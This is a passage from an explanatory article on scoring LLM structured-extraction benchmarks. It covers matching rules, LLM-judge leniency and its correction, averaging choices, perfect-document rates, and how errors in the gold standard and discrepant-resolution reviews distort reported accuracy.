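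So least-cost pairing scores the system leniently. If the model had also invented a record for dizziness with 3 patients, the program would pair it with the missing rash record and count the 3 as correct. Requiring a minimum similarity between paired records helps when records have many fields. Liang and colleagues set the minimum at 0.3, but in a record with two fields, a single shared value gives a similarity of at least 0.5.

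An LLM judge can pair records that share meaning but few characters, such as "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack". Ferguson and colleagues give the judge both lists, the schema and the rule for each field. The judge returns the matched pairs, the gold records the model missed and the output records that match nothing. The program then scores the cells within each pair. A pairing mistake affects every cell in the record and is hard to notice in the final score.

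How a benchmark scores lists can matter as much as how it pairs them. In Contextual AI's benchmark, few fields in the sports results passed, even though most outputs fitted the schema. Ferguson and colleagues explain that structural differences in the nested athlete records count against a whole list, even when most of its values are right.

### One output, several scores

The trial report's gold record has 12 cells with a value, and the model returned 10. If we leave out the nulls, as in classic F1, the score depends only on how many cells match:

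| Matching rule | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, adverse events paired by position | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Exact match, adverse events aligned | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Same, but accepting the reworded outcome | 7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Only the drug, the dose and the number randomised match under the first rule. The model listed headache before nausea, so pairing by position makes all four adverse-event cells wrong. Aligning the events makes three of those cells correct, namely the two event names and the 7 patients with headache. Accepting the reworded outcome brings the total to seven correct cells.

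F1 more than doubles from the first row to the third, even though the model's answers are the same. The third row gives the fairest score, because neither the order of the events nor the wording of the outcome would mislead a reader.

A bad matching rule can also raise the score. Suppose the evaluator kept the records aligned and accepted any text with an edit similarity of at least 0.8. The outcome would still fail, but the model's start date, 2023-03-04, would pass because it differs from the correct 2023-04-03 in two of ten characters, a similarity of exactly 0.8. That also gives seven correct cells and an F1 of 0.64, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the seventh cell is a correct paraphrase or a date that is a month off.

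### LLM judges and partial matches

Judges are useful because they can accept paraphrases that nobody listed in advance, but their scores depend heavily on their instructions, especially the rules for partly correct answers.

*From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drug companies Bayer and Roche extracted details such as diet, fasting and dosing from old reports of animal studies. An LLM judge compared each extracted value with an expert-checked value and labelled it correct, partially correct or incorrect. The F1 calculation counted partially correct values as full true positives.

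One example is "oral" where the expert had written "oral gavage", which means delivery through a tube into the stomach. Bayer's prompt for the judge also treats 28 days and 32 days as partial matches, and does the same for overlapping numerical ranges, so "19-24" gets full credit when the correct answer is "22-25". The prompt lists "filtered water" and "tap water" as synonyms. Some of this leniency is reasonable for finding roughly similar studies. But the companies want to reuse control animals from old studies in place of new ones, and feeding and housing details may matter for that.

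Suppose a system returns 100 values, of which 80 are fully right, 15 partly right and 5 wrong. It scores 95% if partial matches get full credit, as in this study, 87.5% if they get half credit, as in the Message Understanding Conferences and *CroissantMiner*, and 80% if they get none. Bayer's records, which combine extracted values with some from an existing database, had an average F1 of 95.6% across 44 fields. The published counts don't separate full from partial matches, so readers can't recalculate this figure under a stricter rule. The paper also reports no comparison of the judge with human raters.

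Liang and colleagues scored 14 systems twice, once with their matching program and once by asking GPT-4o, as judge, for a mark out of 100. The two rankings are identical except that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash swap places, but the marks are quite different. Claude Opus 4.6 got 73.6 from the program and 62.0 from the judge, while Llama 3.1 70B got 14.3 and 22.8. A judge's mark for a whole database is an impression of quality and shouldn't be read as the share of correct cells.

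The similar rankings are weak evidence that the program's rule captures meaning, because the judge was hardly an independent test of that rule. The judge's prompt contained the program's own criteria, which require numbers to be exactly equal and count text with less than 90% similarity as a mismatch.

### How well does a judge agree with people?

Arda and colleagues provide a much better check. They first had six models rate 60 cells on a three-point scale and compared the ratings with human ones. GLM-5 agreed best, with a kappa of 0.890, weighted to penalize two-grade disagreements more than one-grade ones. After the team revised the instructions and corrected the gold labels, kappa on the same 60 cells fell to 0.708. The first figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the judge that produced the published scores was.

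For a harder test, two authors rated 200 other cells, including extra difficult ones, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the resulting consensus on 71.5% of cells, while the two raters matched each other on 72.0%, a difference of one cell. Kappa was 0.663 for the judge and 0.739 for the raters, which suggests the judge's disagreements tended to be larger.

This comparison favours the judge more than it appears to, because the consensus is easier to match than another rater. On each of the 56 cells where the two raters differed, the third person could agree with at most one of them, so the raters may have matched the consensus on as many as 86% of cells on average. That figure favours the raters, because their ratings went into the consensus, so the fairest test would compare the judge with each rater separately.

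The judge's errors were also mostly lenient. It disagreed with the consensus on 57 cells and gave a higher grade on 45 of them. If every disagreement was by one grade, worth half a point, the judge's average across the sample was about 0.08 too high. The effect on the full benchmark is probably smaller, since the sample was harder than usual. The leniency may come partly from an instruction not to mark down extra detail if it is accurate. The judge was given only the label and the model's answer, not the paper, so it couldn't check whether the detail was accurate.

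Leniency is more of a problem when it raises some systems' scores more than others, as it did here. The judge was too lenient on 26.1% of the cells from other developers' models and 13.8% of those from Anthropic's, though Anthropic's models may have given fewer wrong answers for it to be lenient about. Across the 18 systems in the sample, average scores from the judge and from people had a rank correlation of 0.746, so the judge's ranking is informative but far from exact. With only about 11 cells per system, some of the differences must be due to chance.

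Agreement varied by field as well. The judge matched the consensus on all ten cells about the annotators' demographics, but on only four of ten about how the creators had modified their data. Ten cells are too few to give a reliable rate for one field (the 95% interval for four out of ten is about 17% to 69%), but the results show which fields to examine more closely.

### Auditing a judge and correcting its score

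A single agreement figure can't tell a reader whether a judge makes scores too high or too low. For that, an evaluator needs two error rates:

- a, the share of wrong values that the judge accepts
- r, the share of right values that the judge rejects

If the judge accepts a share s of all the values it sees, the share p that is really right is

p = (s − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a system's values, and an audit finds that it accepts 30% of wrong values and rejects 5% of right ones. The corrected accuracy is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 77%. The correction matters most when the judge's error rates differ between systems. If the judge accepts 80% of the values from each of two systems and rejects 5% of the right values from each, but accepts 10% of one system's wrong values and 40% of the other's, their true accuracies are 82% and 73%.

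To measure these rates, people have to rate a sample of cells without knowing the judge's verdict or which system produced the answer. As with the ground truth, two people should rate each cell and a third should settle the differences. Cells where the output and the label are identical don't need a judge, so it makes sense to draw the sample from the others and apply the correction only to them. The sample should cover every system and type of field. It also needs enough wrong values to estimate *a*. If 90% of the values are right, a random sample of 200 cells contains only about 20 wrong ones.

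Deliberately difficult cells, like those Arda and colleagues added, help find a judge's weaknesses, but the evaluator can estimate the judge's overall error rate from them only by weighting them by how common such cells are in the full set. Planting errors is another easy test. The evaluator copies some gold values, changes a digit or unit or adds or removes a "not", and counts how many of the altered values the judge accepts.

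The published score should come with both error rates, their margins of error, and the judge's exact model version and prompt. Any change to the model, the prompt or the gold labels requires a new audit, as the fall in GLM-5's kappa from 0.890 to 0.708 illustrates.

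## Why can the same outputs give very different accuracy figures?

After evaluators decide which cells match, they still have to turn the matches into a percentage. They can count correct nulls or ignore them, score a failed output as zero or leave it out, and average over cells, fields or documents.

In the trial report example from the first section, the model got 7 of the 14 gold cells right, including the null for the registration number, under exact match with the adverse events aligned. It returned only 12 cells because it missed the rash record.

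| What is counted | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| F1, nulls left out | 2 × 6 / (10 + 12) | 0.55 |
| F1, nulls counted | 2 × 7 / (12 + 14) | 0.54 |
| Gold cells correct, nulls counted | 7 / 14 | 50% |
| Perfect documents | 0 / 1 | 0% |

Counting nulls moves a score towards the model's success rate on empty fields. It barely changes F1 here, because the model got one of the two nulls right, about the same rate as for the other cells. On the invoice in the first section, the model got 11 of 12 nulls right, and counting them raised F1 from 75% to 85%.

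### Failed outputs

Sometimes a system returns nothing usable because it rejects the schema, runs out of time or writes broken JSON. In LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, Zhang and colleagues score such a document as zero. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed this way on 34 of the 370 documents when running on Opus 4.8, and its average F1 was 87.1%. Excluding those failures would raise its average to about 95.9%, just above the 95.6% of the top-ranked system, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, which had no failures.

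But those two averages would cover different documents. Claude Code failed on 31 of the 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields, and LlamaExtract also scored lower on these (89.4%). On the other 335 documents, the averages calculated from the published scores are about 96.2% for LlamaExtract and 95.1% for Claude Code. So on the same documents, LlamaExtract still leads, but by about one point instead of 8.5.

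Scoring failures as zero makes sense for a company that has to process every document. A developer who wants to know how well a model reads the page also needs the score with failures excluded. Scoring failures as zero also gives an empty output the same score as a record full of wrong values, although the empty output does less harm because software can detect it and send the document to a person.

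Time limits create failures too. For *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang and colleagues scored the same saved outputs under two limits. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 averaged an F1 of 93.1% with three hours per document and 75.4% with 30 minutes. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra fell only from 96.3% to 95.3%. Google's Gemini CLI with Argon averaged 61.8% under the longer limit, but 30 of its 100 runs had failed outright. The 70 that finished averaged about 88%.

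### Averages over cells, fields and documents

Suppose a model extracts the vendor, the date and every line-item amount from two invoices, one with 2 line items and the other with 94. It gets everything right except the two dates.

| Average over | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 98 of 100 | 98% |
| Documents | average of 3/4 and 95/96 | 87% |
| Fields | average of 100% (vendor), 0% (date) and 100% (amount) | 67% |
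| Perfect documents | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The cell average is the chance that a randomly chosen cell is right, but it doesn't show that every date is wrong. The field average shows that one column has a problem. The document average gives the longer invoice the same weight as the shorter one. The three averages are equal when every document has the same cells, which happens when the schema has no lists and the evaluator counts nulls.

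Real benchmarks can be just as lopsided. In *ExtractBench Pro*, 22 of the 100 documents contain 84% of the values. Zhang and colleagues average over documents, which gives Gemini CLI with the Hydrogen model 80.3% and the extraction service Pulse 72.1%. Weighting each group of documents by its number of values instead lowers Gemini to roughly 70% and raises Pulse to roughly 91%. The order reverses because Pulse did much better on those 22 documents, scoring 93.8% against Gemini's 68.0%.

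A customer might instead want each page to count equally. In the older *ExtractBench*, 68% of the documents have at most ten pages, but these contain 13% of the pages. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on these short documents and 27.9% on documents of more than 50 pages. Its average over all documents is 79.8%, but weighting the three length groups (up to 10, 11 to 50, and more than 50 pages) by their number of pages gives about 56%.

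Average F1 also depends on whether F1 is calculated before or after averaging across documents. On the long documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average precision of 83.7% and an average recall of 26.5%. Putting those averages into the F1 formula gives 40%, but calculating F1 for each document and then averaging gives the published 27.9%. The results differ because F1 isn't linear. For example, a document with 100% precision and 1% recall raises the average precision but has an F1 of only 2%.

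### One benchmark with scores from 4.6% to 72.9%

Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, from February 2026, combines most of these choices. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models 35 PDFs, each with a schema and a prompt without worked examples. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since succeeded all six.

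A field passes if its score reaches the schema's threshold. A list counts as one field, however many records it has, so the 12,867 values in the ground truth become 3,086 fields per model. Across all six models, 844 of 18,516 fields passed. An unusable output fails on every field.

| Documents | Fields in schema | Fields passed, six models | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 credit agreements | 13 | 439 of 780 | 56.3% |
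| 6 research papers | 16 | 120 of 576 | 20.8% |
| 7 résumés | 31 | 240 of 1,302 | 18.4% |
| 5 sets of sports results | 12 | 45 of 360 | 12.5% |
| 7 company financial filings | 369 | 0 of 15,498 | 0% |
| All 35 | | 844 of 18,516 | 4.6% |

The financial filings make up a fifth of the documents but 84% of the field evaluations, because their schema is long. One failed filing lowers the overall score as much as 28 failed credit agreements. The pass rate is 28.0% without the filings, 25.1% if each of the 35 documents has equal weight, and 21.6% if each of the five kinds of document has equal weight.

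Ferguson and colleagues also report an accuracy of 72.9% among valid outputs, those that were readable and fitted the schema. They caution that these outputs tend to be the easier cases, with simpler schemas and less to write. For example, GPT-5 has the highest accuracy on valid outputs (80.4%) but an overall pass rate of 4.0%. It produced 13 valid outputs, and ten were credit agreements, which had the highest pass rates.

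The 72.9% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts. The valid outputs came from 40 attempts at credit agreements, 14 at research papers, 26 at résumés and 27 at sports results. Together these outputs have 1,874 fields, and all 844 passes must have come from them, which gives a pass rate of 45%. The 72.9% is probably based on a different unit, such as the individual values inside lists, but the paper describes it only as the pass rate on valid outputs.

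These figures are all out of date as a guide to what systems can do, especially the total failure on a 369-field schema. By July 2026, LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* included 18 tax returns with schemas of more than 1,300 fields, and Codex with GPT-5.5 returned usable output for all of them. Across all 35 documents with large schemas, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 90.3% for Codex. Some systems still failed on large schemas, though, and Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of the 35.

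*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites the 4.6% as the pass rate of frontier models but doesn't mention that one schema accounts for most of it.

### Valid JSON and correct values

Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 records from PDF pages and 115 meeting transcripts. Every model received text, including for the PDFs and meetings, so the test doesn't measure how well models read images or understand speech. These are the results for GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall:

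| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Valid JSON that fits the schema | 99.3% |
| Overall score | 87.0% |
| Word overlap with the gold values | 86.9% |
| Values exactly right | 79.8% |
| Outputs exactly right | 46.9% |

The overall score averages seven measures, four of which concern structure, such as whether the right fields are present and whether numbers are stored as numbers. Nearly every model does well on these four, so they raise the average. GLM-4.7 got slightly more values right than GPT-5.4 (80.4%) and more whole outputs right (50.8%), but ranked below it because more of its outputs didn't fit the schema.

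The score for valid JSON was nearly 20 points higher than the score for correct values, which supports the paper's main point that a program can accept a record whose contents are wrong. In one meeting transcript, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". A schema that only requires text would accept both answers.

But some of the gap comes from the strict matching rule. "United States" gets no credit when the gold value is "American", and lists must be in the right order. One of the paper's sample schemas includes a sentence of reasoning, which would have to match the gold sentence exactly. Real accuracy is probably higher than 79.8%. Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning off where they could, so the models might have done better with their normal settings.

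Scores differ widely between sources, which the averages don't show. The best score for exact values was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the PDF pages and 23.7% on the meetings. The meeting transcripts are about eight times as long as the passages, but strict matching probably also lowers the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest on the meetings, got 46.4% there when Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for shared words.

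The Wikipedia passages carry 93% of the weight in the combined figures because there are so many more of them. If the three sources had equal weight, GPT-5.4's combined figure would fall from 79.8% to about 52%. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, would rise from tenth place to first on exact values, because it did much better than the other models on PDF pages.

### From correct cells to perfect documents

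The perfect-document rate is the share of documents in which every scored cell is correct. If each cell is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then for documents with n cells

perfect-document rate = pⁿ

If each document has 100 cells and errors are independent, 99% accuracy per cell means that about 37% of documents (0.99¹⁰⁰) would be perfect. At 95% per cell, fewer than one in a hundred would be. For 90% of documents to be perfect, accuracy per cell would have to be about 99.9%.

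| Accuracy per cell | 10 cells | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Errors are rarely independent, so the formula is only a reference point. Suppose a model extracts 100 documents of 100 cells each, with 99% cell accuracy. If it makes exactly one error in each document, no document is perfect and someone has to correct every one. If all 100 errors fall in a single document, 99% of the documents are perfect.

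Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report both figures for five models on four tasks. The authors work at Cleanlab, a company that sells tools for finding errors in data, and they cleaned or built the ground truth themselves. These are the results for GPT-5, with the share of perfect outputs we would expect if errors were independent:

| Task | Fields | Fields correct | Outputs correct | Expected if independent |
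|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 76% | 73% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30% | 35% |
| Names, dates and amounts in financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 70% | 69% |
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 46% | 30% |

The personal-data task has the highest field accuracy but the second-lowest share of fully correct outputs, largely because it has so many fields. If all 56 categories count as fields, GPT-5 made an average of about 1.2 errors per text. If those errors had been independent, 30% of the outputs would have been fully correct. The actual share was higher, so the errors must have clustered to some extent.

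The 97.9% figure is less impressive than it looks because most of those 56 categories are probably empty in any given text. If a typical text contained six kinds of personal data and nulls counted as correct, a program that found no personal data would still get 50 of 56 fields right, or 89%, although none of its outputs would be entirely correct.

The meaning of "field" also varies between the four tasks. The insurance records have four main fields, each with several subfields, such as the policy number and the holder's name. The published percentages fit 30 documents with four scored fields each, which suggests that one wrong subfield made the whole main field count as wrong. Scoring the subfields separately would probably have given a much higher field accuracy without changing the number of perfect outputs.

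When a test set is small, one document can change which model ranks higher. On the small set of insurance claims, GPT-5 got more fields right than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini (76.7% against 75.0%) but got one fewer claim entirely right (30.0% against 33.3%).

Accuracy also depends on how many values must all be right for an answer to count as correct. In *RealDocBench*, Joshi, Kim and colleagues (2026) score whole questions instead of whole documents, and a question asks for fewer than three values on average. The strongest system, made by their own company, Extend, got 96.0% of values right and answered 90.9% of questions without an error. Claude Opus 4.8 got 93.0% and 87.1%. The gaps between the two measures are much smaller than in the personal-data task because there are fewer values to get wrong. Even so, Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence ranks just above the extraction service Reducto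 on values (89.1% against 88.7%) and just below it on questions (79.6% against 80.5%), though both differences are within the margin of error.

### Results on harder documents in late 2026

By November 2026, many systems scored above 95% on the main measures of most older benchmarks, according to Zhang and colleagues. On the 100 deliberately hard documents of their *ExtractBench Pro*, no system extracted more than 61 without an error:

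| System | Average F1 | Perfect documents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus Max Effort | 92.7% | 56 |
| Datalab Accurate | 82.5% | 42 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.8% | 13 |
| Gemini CLI with Argon | 61.8% | 40 |

GPT-6 Astra has a higher average F1 than Opus 5.5 but two fewer perfect documents. With only 100 documents and one run per system, these differences are too small to favour either. The systems in the last two rows differ far more. Argon failed completely on 30 documents but was often perfect when it finished, while GPT-6.1 Sol returned mostly correct records with errors in nearly all of them. A team that checks every record might prefer Sol, but Argon is better for accepting records unchecked, provided the team can tell which of the finished records are perfect.

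On the 22 documents that test interpretation rules, LlamaExtract's best version had an F1 of 99.7% but extracted only 8 documents perfectly. The documents have about 5,500 values each, so if errors occurred independently at that rate, practically none would be perfect. Errors cluster heavily because a single misread rule can affect many values. For example, one document limits how many points each television programme can contribute to a total, and missing the limit for one programme makes 21 of the 35 answers wrong.

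Zhang and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure complete extraction as well as average accuracy. They point out that many uses require perfect records and that mistakes mean costly human review. That standard is reasonable for a tax form, but a record with one wrong value in 5,500 lowers the perfect-document rate as much as a completely wrong record does. Adding fields that nobody needs also lowers the rate. Average F1 is less sensitive to a single error, so it makes sense to report both, as the paper does.

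For each of 84 documents, at least one of the top three systems extracted everything correctly, so current models are capable of handling most of the documents. The 61% is not an estimate for ordinary paperwork, and it doesn't show how far the systems are from human performance, which nobody measured.

Scores fall again if a system also has to show where it found each value, which is called grounding. GPT-6 Astra's F1 was 72.2% when a value counted only with a box around the right place on the page, a test that covered only the 81 documents with marked locations. In the older *ExtractBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured 95.6% for LlamaExtract Agentic Plus on values alone, 84.9% when it also had to give the right page, and 46.4% when it had to mark the exact words. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% on values but zero on both grounding measures because it returned no locations.

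### What an accuracy report must state

A reader can interpret an accuracy figure only if the report also gives:

- the number and kinds of documents, the number of scored cells, and the share of those cells that are null in the ground truth
- the matching rule for each field, including any partial credit, and the method for pairing records
- whether correct nulls count, and whether a list counts as one field or as many cells
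- the number of failed outputs, their causes, and whether they score zero
- what the average is over, with separate results for each field and kind of document
- the perfect-document rate alongside the cell accuracy
- the model version, its settings, any time limit and the date of the run

A report should also give a margin of error and explain where the ground truth came from. If the team can publish the outputs and the result for each cell, readers can calculate most of the other figures themselves. For example, Ferguson and colleagues give counts by kind of document, so readers can recalculate their 4.6% with different weights. Their 72.9% remains unclear because the paper doesn't give the counts behind it.

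## What happens to the score when the ground truth is wrong?

If a label is wrong, a model gets no credit for the correct answer and gets credit for repeating the mistake. The effect on the score depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether the model tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

### The score against an imperfect gold standard

Let a be the probability that the model is right about a cell, and g the probability that the gold standard is right. Suppose their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely than usual to fail on the cells that the annotators got wrong. The two agree when both are right, or when both are wrong and give the same wrong answer. If c is the probability that two wrong answers coincide, then

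agreement = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)c

A field with only two possible answers has only one wrong answer, so any two mistakes match and c is 1. For a name or a number, two unrelated mistakes rarely match, so c is close to 0.

Suppose a model is right about a yes/no field 98% of the time, and the gold standard is right 96.3% of the time. Then

agreement = 0.98 × 0.963 + 0.02 × 0.037 = 0.944

The model scores 94.4%, although it is more accurate than the gold standard. Even a perfect model would score only 96.3%.

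A model that copies every error in the gold standard and makes no others scores 100%, but its true accuracy is 96.3%. It scores more than five points higher than the more accurate model. A real model could come close to this if it learned from the same annotators' labels, or if it wrote the drafts they corrected to make the gold standard.

If a model's errors are independent of the gold standard's errors, and the gold standard is right more than half the time, the model's expected score cannot exceed the gold standard's accuracy. So if a gold standard is 96.3% accurate and a model scores 99% on a large test set, the model must share some of the gold standard's errors.

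An evaluator who knows g can turn the formula around to estimate the model's true accuracy from its score S:

a = (S − (1 − g)c) / (g − (1 − g)c)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives an equivalent correction for people who check a model's answers and sometimes misjudge them. It has the same form as the correction for an LLM judge. The result is quite sensitive to g, as these figures for a yes/no field and a score of 94.4% show:

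| Assumed accuracy of the gold standard | Corrected accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 98% | 96% |
| 96.3% | 98% |
| 95% | 99% |
| 94% | over 100%, which is impossible |

Evaluators seldom know how accurate the ground truth is to within a percentage point, so it makes sense to report a range. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head CT scans, reported one because its dataset kept only the radiologists' consensus, not their separate readings. It recalculated the software's accuracy for several assumed error rates in the consensus. It also drew 50,000 random pairs of error rates and discarded those that implied a negative number of patients.

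The correction fails if the model makes the same errors as the annotators. For the model that copies every error in the ground truth, the corrected accuracy is 104%.

### How often is a careful gold standard wrong?

*Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia et al., 2025) measured this on 1,020 abstracts of randomised trials in rheumatology. For each abstract, two health professionals with training in statistics or epidemiology independently recorded whether the trial tested a drug and how many patients it randomised. A third person settled their disagreements. Most systematic reviews treat this procedure as the gold standard.

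The team then gave the same two tasks to eight open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters each. When at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the gold label, a fourth reviewer re-examined the abstract. The team called the revised labels the "platinum standard".

| | Drug or not | Number randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts re-examined | 88 | 45 |
| Labels changed | 38 (43%) | 18 (40%) |
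| Estimated accuracy of the original gold standard | 96.3% | 98.3% |

Even when four or more models agreed against the gold label, the reviewer usually kept the label. But 38 wrong labels in 1,020 are enough to matter when the systems being tested differ by only a point or two.

Of the 38 changes, 37 were from "drug" to "not a drug". Slips of attention would probably have gone in both directions, so the original reviewers may have had a broader idea of what counts as a drug. The two reviewers had also disagreed on most of the re-examined abstracts, so labels that needed an adjudicator are good candidates for a second check.

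The errors in the number of patients had a simpler cause. Some abstracts, like the invented trial report, give only the size of each arm, so the reader has to add them up. Individual reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate on these abstracts than on the others, while individual models were only three to six points less accurate. Adjudication caught most of the reviewers' mistakes, but the gold standard was only 97% accurate on these abstracts, compared with 99.9% on the others.

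Other studies have found higher error rates. Vinatier and colleagues had an expert recheck disputed labels. The expert changed about a third of those on data sharing, 10 of 60 on reporting guidelines, and 10 of 55 on registration. They also cite a methodological review in which single reviewers typically made errors in 15% to more than 40% of extractions, and double extraction reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

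*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes a similar problem in labels about machine-learning papers. After the labels had passed quality checks, the team re-annotated 100 of them with help from GPT-4.1 mini's outputs and found 26 wrong. Many of the errors were about whether people or a model had written a dataset's annotations. This error rate isn't directly comparable with the one from Vinatier and colleagues, because they checked only disputed labels, which are more likely to be wrong.

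### Accepting an answer only when enough models agree

Courvoisier and colleagues also tested whether their small models could replace the reviewers. A rule such as "four of five" accepts an answer if at least four of five models give it, and otherwise leaves the abstract to a person. They tried every combination of the eight models. The table gives medians across combinations, with accuracy measured against the platinum standard:

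| Rule | Drug or not: answered | Drug or not: accuracy | Number randomised: answered | Number randomised: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| Four of five | 86.6% | 97.8% | 89.9% | 99.2% |

A stricter agreement rule gives more accurate answers but fewer of them. With three models on the drug question, requiring two to agree produced an answer for 99.8% of abstracts and was right 92.9% of the time. Requiring all three to agree raised accuracy to 98.2% but left almost a quarter of the abstracts without an answer.

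Using weaker models mostly reduced the number of answers rather than their accuracy. On the drug question under the four-of-five rule, the most accurate combinations answered about 90% of abstracts and the least accurate about 80%. This is useful because a team often doesn't know in advance which models suit its documents. Running five models on all the abstracts took less than seven hours.

Courvoisier and colleagues conclude that several of these rules match or exceed the human gold standard while covering at least 85% of abstracts. But the comparison favours the models, because the 97.8% is based only on abstracts where the models agreed, which are probably easier than average, while the gold standard's 96.3% is based on all abstracts. A fairer test would compare the two on the same abstracts.

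The platinum standard is also biased towards the models. A case qualified for re-examination when four of the five models contradicted the gold label, and the label changed if the reviewer agreed with the models. When the models agreed with the gold label, nobody checked whether both were wrong.

### Why checking only the disagreements inflates the score

Suppose a model and a gold standard each fill in 1,000 yes/no cells, and we somehow know the truth:

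| | Gold right | Gold wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 930 | 20 |
| Model wrong | 30 | 20 |

The model is right about 950 of 1,000 cells, so its true accuracy is 95.0%. It disagrees with the gold standard on 50 cells. A perfect reviewer examines these and corrects the 20 where the gold standard is wrong. The model now matches the gold standard on 970 cells and scores 97.0%. The score is two points too high because the model and the gold standard had the same wrong answer on 20 other cells, which nobody reviewed.

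The gold standard also looks more accurate than it is, because the review finds only 20 of the 40 wrong labels. This suggests an accuracy of 98.0%, but the true accuracy is 96.0%.

In this example the original score was exactly right. The model matched the uncorrected gold standard on 950 cells. Both were right on 930 of these and wrong on the other 20. The model lost 20 points for gold errors it avoided and gained 20 for gold errors it repeated, so the errors cancelled out. The review corrected only the gold errors that had lowered the model's score.

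On a yes/no field, the review brings the score closer to the truth only if the model repeats fewer than a third of the gold standard's errors. If the model's errors are independent of the gold standard's, a model that is 95% accurate repeats about 5% of them, and the review helps a lot. If the model makes errors on the same ambiguous sentences as the annotators, the review can move the score further from the truth.

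Medical statisticians have known about this bias for decades. They call the procedure discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. Researchers used it to evaluate new diagnostic tests when the existing test was imperfect, by running a third test on only those patients for whom the new and existing tests disagreed. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against revising results in this way and gives an example with 220 patients:

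| | Before the third test | After the third test | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement or accuracy of the new test | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Share of ill patients the new test detects | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

The new and existing tests agreed on 211 patients and were both wrong about seven of them. Six of these seven were ill, so the revised results don't show most of the illnesses the new test missed. The same could happen in extraction if the model and the annotator both overlook a value in a footnote. Both would record null, the cell would count as a correct null, and no reviewer would see the omission.

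The FDA points out that the revised agreement can never be lower than the original. Even deciding the disputed cells by coin flip would raise it. In the example with 1,000 cells, coin flips would settle about 25 of the 50 disputed cells in the model's favor. The model would then score about 97.5%, half a point more than after an expert's review.

Despite this, researchers still correct gold standards in the same way. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide which of 790 references belong in a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. The team rechecked a label only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted it in all ten runs. The two reviewers, who saw the models' decisions, changed five references from "include" to "exclude". The team then scored both models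 against the new labels.

The changes may well have been right. Fagerberg and colleagues think the original library contained related publications, such as protocols, that didn't meet the criteria themselves. But only 93 references remained in the "include" group, so a model that found all of them and excluded the five relabeled references would score 100% on the new labels and 95% on the old ones.

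*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) handles wrong labels more carefully. The task was to decide whether a sentence argues for a claim, against it or neither. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on 31 sentences about the minimum wage. A review found that GPT-4o was right and the annotators wrong about 13 of these, and that both were wrong about another. Counting the 13 in the model's favour would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%, but the paper calls this premature because nobody had checked the sentences on which the model and annotators agreed. The percentages imply about 169 such sentences. If 5% of the agreed labels were wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 87%.

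The same doubt applies to the gold standard's 96.3% accuracy in the rheumatology study. It depends on the assumption that the 932 drug labels nobody re-examined are correct. If 1% of them were wrong, the accuracy would be about 95.4%.

### Better ways to correct a gold standard

One improvement is a blind check, in which the reviewer sees the document and the two candidate values in random order, without knowing which came from the model. The fourth reviewer in the rheumatology study, by contrast, could read the models' reasons, which may have helped to find an overlooked sentence but may also have made a wrong answer persuasive.

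Blind review reduces the reviewer's bias but doesn't find errors shared by the model and the gold standard. To find those, the reviewer also has to check a random sample of the cells on which the two agree. The FDA says an unbiased estimate needs both this sample and a reliable way to determine the truth. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a gold standard, likewise says discrepant analysis is not generally recommended.

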